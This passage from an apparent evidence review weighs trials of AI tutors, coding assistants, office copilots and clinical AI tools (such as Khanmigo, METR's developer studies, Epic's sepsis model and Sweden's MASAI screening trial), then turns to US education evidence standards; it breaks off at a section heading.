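Younger students used a reading tutor even less. Stanford researchers ran trials in two districts that had set aside time for an AI reading tutor and expected two 30-minute sessions a week. According to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Adding human tutors to encourage them raised use but not achievement. The trials therefore don't show whether the software works when used as planned.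 As the researcher Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." The low use is still relevant evidence for a district deciding whether to buy the tutor.

Low use of AI tutors is not inevitable. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes Goblins, a maths website available to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Its AI tutor talks aloud and draws on a whiteboard, and teachers choose the problems. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who did less. Motivation may explain part of that difference, because keener students practise more. Two problems a week is also little practice, and only 6 percent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

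### Did the AI add anything to the practice?

The Tennessee trial didn't directly measure Khanmigo's own effect, because no group used Khan Academy without it. Students in the chosen grades got the tutor together with a particular practice program and exercises matched to their test scores. In the other grades, many students used rival software that also adapts to the student.

Earlier research suggests that most of the gain came from practice rather than from Khanmigo. The study of more than 200,000 Khan Academy students, mentioned at the start of the report, implies a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice without AI, or 0.0086 SD in classrooms where practice was most productive. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. Students in Tennessee gained 0.08 SD, so Khanmigo could have contributed as much as 0.03 SD or nothing, and the standard error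 of 0.04 SD is too large to tell. The earlier study did not use a lottery, so even this range is rough.

Oreopoulos and Low also looked within the group that had the tutor for signs that it helped. Students who mastered more skills improved more, and those who chatted more improved slightly more, but the link with chatting disappeared after adjusting for the number of skills mastered. A good tutor would help by getting students to master more skills, and the adjustment removes that benefit, so this is only limited evidence against the tutor. Weaker students may also ask for more help, which would hide a real effect.

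*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a later experiment in the same district that separates the effect of the AI from that of the software. A lottery gave more than 6,000 middle schoolers practice software either with or without AI help. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in which AI help improved accuracy on the next question, while the effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and imprecisely estimated. So the AI probably helps students with the problem in front of them. Whether they learn more maths in a fixed amount of time depends on whether the better answers make up for the lost practice.

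### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o that uses each instructor's course materials to answer questions. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the university asked Jing Liu, who directs its centre for educational data science, to test it. In autumn 2025, Liu's team grouped 30 instructors by course and used a lottery to give the chatbot to half of them.

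In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a study of 2,379 students, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course. Students with access to the chatbot got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their recorded participation in the online course system, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. They also viewed fewer course pages and were active on fewer days. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

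These effects are very large. A fall of 0.37 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 36th, and few school programmes change results by that much in either direction.

### How could a chatbot that few students opened do this?

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Use was concentrated in one or two science and maths courses. The chatbot also wasn't really a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default. Only two instructors had it set to guide students instead at the end of the term. Bartanen would expect so little use to have no measurable effect.

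The arithmetic supports him. If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, an average fall of 0.37 SD would require a fall of about 2.5 SD among users (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student below the first percentile. It is not credible that users fell that far, or that their participation fell by the 6 SD that would also be required.

The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the chatbot but never used it. The university takes this as a lesson about how to introduce such tools. But a large effect among students who never used the chatbot could also mean that the two groups differed from the start.

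The groups could easily have differed by chance, because the lottery assigned instructors rather than individual students. Instructors usually grade their own classes and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online. If a few strict graders, or a few instructors who rarely use the course system, happened to land in the chatbot group, that could produce both results even if the chatbot had no effect. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimate a fall in grades of 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10 percent level, so the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. This implies a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.18 SD, compared with about 0.04 SD if the lottery had assigned the 2,379 students individually.

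The summary of the first version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (October 2026), gave only the 0.37, not that broader estimate. The newer summary reports both. Classes within the same course are more alike, which is a good reason to prefer that comparison, but it uses fewer instructors, and it matters whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (2026), a conference listing, describes the study as having more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students, and if some of those instructors dropped out after the lottery, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

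The chatbot could still have affected students who never opened it. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) relays the explanation that an official chatbot on the course page may have made using ChatGPT for coursework seem more acceptable. Instructors may also have relied on the chatbot and put less effort into the course site. The researchers could test the first explanation by asking students in both groups how much they used other AI tools, and the second by counting what instructors posted. Grades from the same instructors' earlier classes would show whether instructors in the chatbot group were already stricter.

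Bartanen's critique is a strong reason not to cite this trial as proof that AI tutoring lowers grades. The trial is still useful because its estimate is so far below zero that simply adding a chatbot to a course is unlikely to produce a large benefit. That is easy to believe, given how few students opened the chatbot.

An older kind of chatbot did better by messaging students first, so they did not have to decide to start a conversation. Meyer, Page and Mata found that its messages to undergraduates in large courses raised final grades and got more students to use support such as tutoring.

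### AI that helps a human tutor

Tutor CoPilot avoids the problem of reluctant students by giving the AI to the tutor. While a human tutor chats with a student online, the system suggests replies, and the tutor decides whether to use them. Stanford researchers tested it in a randomised trial with the company FEV Tutor. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic. AI Directory's *Studies find AI tutoring helps best with human tutors* reports a gain of about 9 points for students of less experienced tutors.

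Weaker tutors gained most, which makes sense because an expert already knows what the AI would suggest. A reader's letter in Marginal Revolution, *Jonathan Bechtel on AI tutoring (from my email)* (2025), says that inexperienced tutors caught up with seasoned ones after six weeks. For a company that struggles to recruit good tutors, that could matter more than the average effect. But the researchers measured the outcome with a check at the end of each session on what the student had just covered, and scores on such a check are much easier to improve than scores on a broad test months later. FEV Tutor has since gone bankrupt, so nobody can buy the exact service the researchers tested.

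Later trials have tested related but different ideas. *Research Notes*, from Stanford, describes two newer randomised trials in which AI inside live, chat-based maths tutoring improved results. One is Google and Eedi's British trial, in which the AI wrote the messages and a human checked them. This gave the AI a larger role than it has in Tutor CoPilot, where it advises the human who writes the messages. Like Tutor CoPilot's results, the newer ones were positive, which is encouraging, but Google and Eedi were testing their own product. A true replication would give Tutor CoPilot to another company's tutors and measure the students' scores on an outside test at the end of the year.

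In all these trials, the student was already in a conversation, so the results can't predict what happens when students have to ask for help themselves, as they did in Tennessee.

### How much evidence is there?

Stanford's AI Hub for Education tracks studies that can show cause and effect, meaning randomised trials and careful comparisons that come close to them. Its March 2026 review of AI in schools found only 20 such studies out of about 800. The November update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found 52.

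Few of these studies come from American schools. The March review included no studies of AI tools for students in American schools, and the November update added five. Stanford's reviewers say school leaders can use the findings as guidance but should not assume they apply nationwide. The update covers papers only through June 2026, so it does not include the later Khanmigo trial.

Stanford's March review reported that students who practised for exams with general-purpose chatbots did worse on closed-book tests than students with textbooks, as Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. A separate Stanford brief on tutoring, summarised in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, concludes that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. Susanna Loeb, who leads Stanford's tutoring research centre, told LA School Report that no solid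 research shows AI tutoring can work at scale in the US. The head of Amira, a company that sells an AI reading tutor, disagrees and says many independent teams have found that its product works. Both could be right if the studies he has in mind had much better attendance than a typical school gets.

### Why the results differ

Chance explains some of the spread in these results. The Khanmigo result (0.06 SD) and Maryland's result for all courses (−0.29 SD) are only about two standard errors apart, so the two trials conflict less than they appear to. But chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the Khanmigo result and the 0.23 SD that Fischer and colleagues found, which is well outside the Khanmigo interval. Part of that gap must come from the tests, because Fischer and colleagues tested students on material they had just studied, while the Tennessee students took a broad maths test.

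Low engagement best explains the small gains in Tennessee and the lack of gains in Stanford's reading trials. It doesn't explain why grades would fall, and more use might not help. The students in Turkey used their chatbots a lot during practice, but those with the ordinary chatbot still learned less.

The tutor's design clearly matters, but the evidence on which designs work best is mixed. In Turkey, a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm. But Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than students who had to read on their own first. The results may differ because adults preparing for a paid exam use a chatbot more sensibly than teenagers in a maths lesson.

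AI can also displace other useful study. Students in the Hamilton County software experiment attempted fewer questions when they had AI, and Maryland students may have taken part less in their courses.

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Students use the tutor too little | A lottery that makes some students consult the tutor after each mistake and leaves it optional for others |
| The tutor is badly designed | A lottery between versions of the same tutor, such as one that gives hints and one that gives answers |
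| AI displaces other study | Records of total study time, questions attempted and other AI use in every group |
| Chance | Repeating the trial with many more classes or instructors, and publishing the result either way |

One large experiment could cover most of this. Every student would have the same practice software, supervised time and outside test, but would be randomly assigned to have no AI, a tutor available on request or a tutor that stepped in after mistakes. If the AI adds 0.03 SD to what the software achieves alone, the trial would need about 17,000 students in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, or perhaps 5,000 if it adjusts for earlier test scores. Few outside researchers could recruit that many, but Khan Academy expected Khanmigo to reach more than a million students in 2025–26 and could randomly switch the tutor on or off for each student.

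## Do claimed gains in work and medicine hold up?

Employers want finished work and hospitals want healthier patients, but studies of AI often measure more immediate effects, such as how fast people write code or how complete a clinician's notes are. Researchers have now measured both for several tools. Gains in finished work or patient health are usually smaller than the immediate gains, or too small to detect.

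### One web server, then three companies

GitHub, a Microsoft company, sells Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a developer types. GitHub's researchers asked 95 developers to write a basic web server, and those with Copilot took about 56 percent less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that this productivity figure was repeated more often than any other, though it comes from a single two-hour exercise. The task also suited the tool, because models learn from public code, which contains many simple web servers.

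Later trials tested Copilot on ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. A lottery decided who got Copilot first. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more tasks a week, measured in pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review). The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

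*Vibe Coding* describes this as roughly half of GitHub's figure, but GitHub's figure measures time saved, while this one measures output. Someone who needs 56 percent less time can do about 2.3 times as much work in the same period (1 ÷ 0.44), which is 127 percent more. Measured as output, the gain in the companies was about a fifth of the gain in the experiment.

The 26 percent gain is also only for developers who used Copilot. Between 30 and 40 percent of the developers never tried it, and at Microsoft only 8.5 percent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. If 60 percent of the developers offered Copilot used it, the average gain across the whole group would be about 16 percent. Recent hires and junior staff gained most, and Cui and colleagues found no significant gain for senior developers. Microsoft employees were among the researchers, so the usual caution about vendor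 evaluations applies.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a lottery decided whether they could use AI on each one. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can raise the number of pull requests just by encouraging people to split the same work into more pieces.

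| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The interval for the measured result runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the trial is decent evidence of a slowdown but weak evidence of its size. It doesn't prove that AI slows programmers down in general, though many people cited it as proof. These developers knew their own code extremely well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

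The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect, about 40 percentage points, is more useful to a buyer than the slowdown. The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but they only had to record how long each task took. To estimate the time AI had saved, they had to imagine doing the same work without it, and people answering surveys about time savings have to do the same.

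### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the 10 developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result is statistically significant.

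*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

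Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 5 percent on seven of ten equally long tasks and by 60 percent on the other three. The average saving is 21.5 percent. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5 percent. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the remaining tasks, but they are no longer typical of the developer's work.

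METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound and thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speedup of 6 percent and reaches about 20 percent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup, so the 20 percent figure shows how large a speedup selection could hide and is not a best guess.

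Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a whole task by itself) was running, and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. As tools improve, fewer people will agree to go without them, so trials of this kind will get harder to run.

### More code than software

Most of the 2026 studies of coding agents track developers' work after they adopt a tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft's engineers from January to April 2026, when many of them began using Anthropic's Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI. Early adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests than a forecast based on engineers who used neither tool (interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent), and the gain lasted through the four months.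 Microsoft's engineers had had older versions of Copilot for years, so this is the benefit of adding agents to other AI tools rather than the benefit of using AI at all.

The adopters were not chosen at random. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for an effect as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found none. That makes it less likely that the gap between adopters and others was already growing, but adopters may still have been starting busier projects in January.

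Two other results from the study deserve less weight. Engineers completed 50 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. But an engineer who is on holiday or in meetings all week will use the agent less and finish less code. The gain also appeared to be twice as large with Copilot CLI as with Claude Code. Microsoft owns Copilot CLI, as the researchers point out, and different engineers had access to each tool, so this evidence isn't a sound basis for choosing between them.

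A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent, as a multiple of what it would have been without these tools.

| Output | Multiple |
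|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

A 30 percent rise in releases is a large gain, but someone who judged the tools by lines of code would expect a gain over fifty times as large. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

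In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern across whole companies, using records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, close to Microsoft's 24. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. A gain of 5 or 10 percent remains possible and could easily pay for the software. Chen and Stratton trace the bottleneck to review, where colleagues took longer to check the code, commented more and sent more of it back.

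Reviewing code may also be harder for people who didn't write it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished more of the game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They did little better than the chatbot group when extending the game without the agent. The study tested students rather than professional developers and used GPT-4.1, which is now old, but the result resembles that of the Turkish maths classes, where better practice scores did not lead to better test scores.

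Developers' estimates remain far higher than these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may well be unusually keen on AI.

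All these measurements end by spring 2026, and coding agents have improved considerably since. The gains may now be larger, particularly if agents can do more of the reviewing. But a company can't assume that its finished output has grown as fast as the amount of code it produces.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

Office work leaves fewer records than programming, so evaluators rely more on asking people. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 employees in about a dozen organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs (UK Government, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*). Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). That is about 6 percent of a 7.4-hour working day.

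The figure could be right, but nobody timed the work. If civil servants misjudge their savings half as badly as METR's developers did, the true figure could be well below zero. They may judge better, because summarising a meeting is a more familiar and repetitive task than fixing a software bug.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, published its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which newspapers and trade sites treated as a contradiction. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) quotes it as finding small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot than without. The evaluators "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity".

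The two evaluations don't really conflict. The larger one reports how many minutes users think they saved, while the department also asked whether those savings led to more work getting done. Staff may spend the saved time checking Copilot's output, improving their work in ways nobody measures, or taking longer breaks.

Civil Service World's headline says the trial found "no productivity improvement", but the department reported only that it found no evidence of one. The evaluation used diaries, interviews and usage records, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. These methods could hardly detect a 6 percent rise in a department's output, especially when that output is policy advice and trade negotiations. The sample was also limited, since about 700 of the 1,000 licences went to volunteers and only about 300 people agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data, as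 Computing reports in *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

A more informative trial would take place in an office whose work can be counted, such as one that answers letters or decides benefit claims, and would give Copilot to half the teams, chosen at random. The evaluators could then count the cases each team closed and how many came back with errors. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had a comparison group, surveying staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 users, but the comparison still relied on survey answers.

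### Do saved minutes reach the payslip?

Denmark keeps detailed records of everyone's pay and hours, so researchers can look for effects of AI without relying on workers' memories. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked those records to surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as journalism, teaching and software development. Users reported saving an average of about 3 percent of their working time, or about 13 minutes a day, which is half the British figure.

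Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and made the same comparison between workplaces. They found no effect on pay or hours. The 2026 version of their study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The result is the same for heavy users, early adopters and people who reported large time savings.

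The Danish data are good evidence against large early changes in pay but weak evidence about productivity, because the chatbots could have saved time without measurably raising pay. If employers had passed a 3 percent time saving on to workers in full, the study would have detected it. If they had passed on a quarter of it, pay would have risen by less than 1 percent, too little for the study to distinguish from zero. Pay can also lag behind output for years, because many employers set wages through yearly reviews or collective agreements.

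The new version puts more emphasis on what did change. Employers gave workers new tasks, such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems. Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that too few did so to raise average earnings.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), by contrast, reports that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. According to a Brookings review, the evidence on AI and jobs is inconclusive, and claims of harm to particular groups are premature. In any case, job losses are a poor test of whether a tool works. A firm can cut hiring because AI does the work well, because managers expect it to, or because interest rates have risen.

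### Epic's sepsis alerts

Medicine has an older and clearer example of a developer's figures not holding up in everyday use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic, an American supplier of electronic hospital record systems, built a model that uses patients' records to score their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

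In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and guessing would achieve 50 percent.

At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but still missed two thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was correct. For a hospital, the most relevant number may be the 183 patients with sepsis, or 7 percent of the sepsis cases, whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. In most of the other sepsis cases, the model either missed the sepsis or flagged it after doctors had already acted.

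Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection is fair for the alert threshold, but changing the threshold cannot improve how well the model ranks patients, so the lack of tuning does not explain the fall to 63 percent.

A later Michigan study (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) suggests one reason such models can seem more accurate than they are. Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they counted only those from before a doctor first ordered a blood culture. The model uses data from the medical record, which can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, so a test that includes later scores can overstate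 how well the model predicts sepsis on its own.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing the definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the old version, so they are a poor guide to how well the new one works. A hospital can test the new version by running it for a few months without showing staff the alerts, and counting how many sepsis cases it flags before doctors do.

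Even the old version may have helped in the right setting. At a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly chose which emergency patients' alerts the staff would see. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so someone was ready to act on them. The trial had only about 600 patients, but it measured the alerts' effect on care rather than the model's predictive accuracy, which the Michigan studies measured.

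### Mammograms in Sweden

The evidence for AI-supported breast screening is much stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that routine or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks to help them. This is a demanding comparison because two expert readers are already a high standard. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial.

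Interim results showed that the AI routine cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, add the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

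The AI routine caused no more false alarms than two radiologists did. Cancers found between screenings matter most because they include those the screening missed and tend to be more aggressive. There were 12 percent fewer of these with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI routine was not much worse than two radiologists, meaning at most 20 percent more of these cancers. It met that aim but did not show that AI reduces them.

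The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. Others are probably tumours that AI caught years early, which is the purpose of screening. A few might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment while still raising the share found at screening. Later screening rounds should help separate these explanations, because tumours caught early in one group will turn up later in the other.

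A health service short of radiologists can already use this result, which shows similar or better detection with much less reading time. Countries where one radiologist reads each scan, as is common in the United States, would need their own trial because the comparison would be different.

### Better notes and the same recovery in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most patients. Its tool AI Consult reads the officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda studied the tool with OpenAI, which supplied the model. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. All the officers who answered a survey said it improved care.

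A later randomised trial measured whether patients got better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first trials of generative AI to do so. The tool was randomly assigned to 52 of 103 clinical officers, according to ReachMD. Reviewers who didn't know which officers had the tool again judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of those who did to be better. But among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest, epocrates reports. The difference was not statistically significant, and experts found no serious harm from the tool.

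The trial was too small to show that the better notes made no difference to patients. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the confidence interval for the difference in treatment failures runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer to 0.8 more, and it is wider after accounting for patients who share an officer. If every treatment failure came from an error and the tool prevented 13 percent of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.74 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that fall would require some 43,000 patients per group, about nine times as many as the trial had.

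Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinical officer writes down, so even a good tool has few failures to prevent, and its value may lie in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi officer who heard an odd sound in a baby's chest and, after a prompt from the tool, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent the baby home. One such story can't show how often the tool helps, but such rare cases would also barely change the average outcome in a trial where most patients have coughs and stomach aches. A trial limited to patients with dangerous symptoms could measure how often the tool helps them, and would need far fewer people.

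The trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might give better advice, but the rate of treatment failure would already be just as low without it.

### Do 95 percent of AI pilots fail?

Claims that AI projects fail can rest on evidence as weak as any vendor's. In August 2025, Fortune reported in a headline that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, and the figure has since appeared in many presentations. The headline referred to *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, Zava (2026) tried to trace the figure but could not reconstruct it.

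The report draws on 52 interviews with executives and 153 survey responses that its researchers collected at conferences. According to the report, about 5 percent of custom AI tools for businesses reached production, meaning regular use. It also claims that about 95 percent of organisations had seen no measurable return around six months after a pilot. These are separate claims, and neither means that 95 percent of pilots fail.

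The failure rate in the first claim includes many companies that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60 percent of organisations had looked into custom tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into production. So a quarter of those that ran a pilot put the tool into production, which makes the failure rate 75 percent at most. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50 percent had run a pilot and 40 percent had gone on to regular use, or four in five of those that ran a pilot.

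The second claim depends on what counts as a return. Few companies can isolate a new tool's effect on profit within six months, and companies that didn't try will also report no measurable return. If the 5 percent came from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, and even a random sample of 52 would give a confidence interval from about 1 to 16 percent. This sample was not random, and the report warns that companies willing to discuss their difficulties may differ from those that declined.

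Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, said publicly that he could not find where the 95 percent figure came from and asked the authors to release their data or retract it. Zava adds that Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of product the report recommends. Buyers who discount vendors' success stories because the vendors stand to gain from them should discount this figure too.

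Two months after the Fortune headline, a survey linked to Wharton found that roughly three in four business leaders saw positive returns from AI. Those leaders were also judging their own projects, and a "positive" return is a much easier standard to meet than a measurable effect on profit. Both surveys could be accurate about what executives said, but neither compared companies that ran a pilot with similar ones that didn't, so the results don't show whether a particular company's pilot is likely to pay off.

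## What do existing evidence standards require?

A buyer who wants better evidence than a survey of executives can start with the rules that education departments, health agencies and research charities have written. These rules keep out a lot of bad evidence, but many predate today's AI products, and few cover what happens when ordinary users get the tool.

### American schools can rely on one good study

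The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal law on schools, sorts evidence into four tiers:

- Strong evidence comes from an experiment, normally a randomised trial.
- Moderate evidence comes from a comparison of similar groups formed without a lottery.
- Promising evidence comes from a study that links use of a product to better results and adjusts for differences between users and non-users.
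- A product "demonstrates a rationale" if research suggests that it should work and somebody is still studying whether it does.

Evidence rated strong, moderate or promising must include a statistically significant benefit. For competitive grants, the U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) also normally requires strong and moderate evidence to cover at least 350 people at more than one site, with no overriding evidence of harm.

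Almost any new AI tool can reach the lowest of ESSA's four evidence tiers, which is often enough for federal funding. According to the California Department of Education, schools need one of the top three tiers only for federal school improvement money, and the law's other main programmes accept all four. A vendor that advertises "ESSA evidence" may therefore not have measured any benefit. Khan Academy's early comparison of heavy and light users would probably count as "promising", the third tier.

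A single lucky trial can be enough to meet even the strong tier. If 350 students are split evenly and the true effect is 0.10 SD, the trials that pass will show an average effect of 0.27 SD because of the winner's curse.

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse checks the quality of studies, and its rules exclude many vendor case studies. It does not review simple before-and-after comparisons, and it fails studies that compare one school using a product with one school that doesn't (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022). It also rejects tests that match the product too closely. In subjects with plenty of independent tests, it ignores tests made by the developer when it rates a single study.

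Other rules are looser than a buyer might expect. The clearinghouse sets no minimum length for a trial. It also accepts a combined package as a single intervention, so a trial of an AI club that includes extra study time could pass without showing what the AI contributed. But most participants must be in the United States or one of five other English-speaking countries, which rules out the AI tutor trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Turkey, regardless of their quality.

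The clearinghouse's future is uncertain. The Trump administration made heavy cuts to the clearinghouse's parent agency in 2025, and KQED cites the clearinghouse's contract as an example of work the Department of Education only partly restarted. A February 2026 department report proposed narrowing the clearinghouse to practice guides and other tools that teachers are likely to use, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). Practice guides recommend teaching methods and do not focus on branded products, so a school choosing between two AI tutors could lose the reviews it most needs. The department has not committed to the proposal. Education Week (2026) reports that by August 2026 the agency was planning new research grants, after apparently awarding only one competitive grant in 2025.

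### Padlocks for English trials

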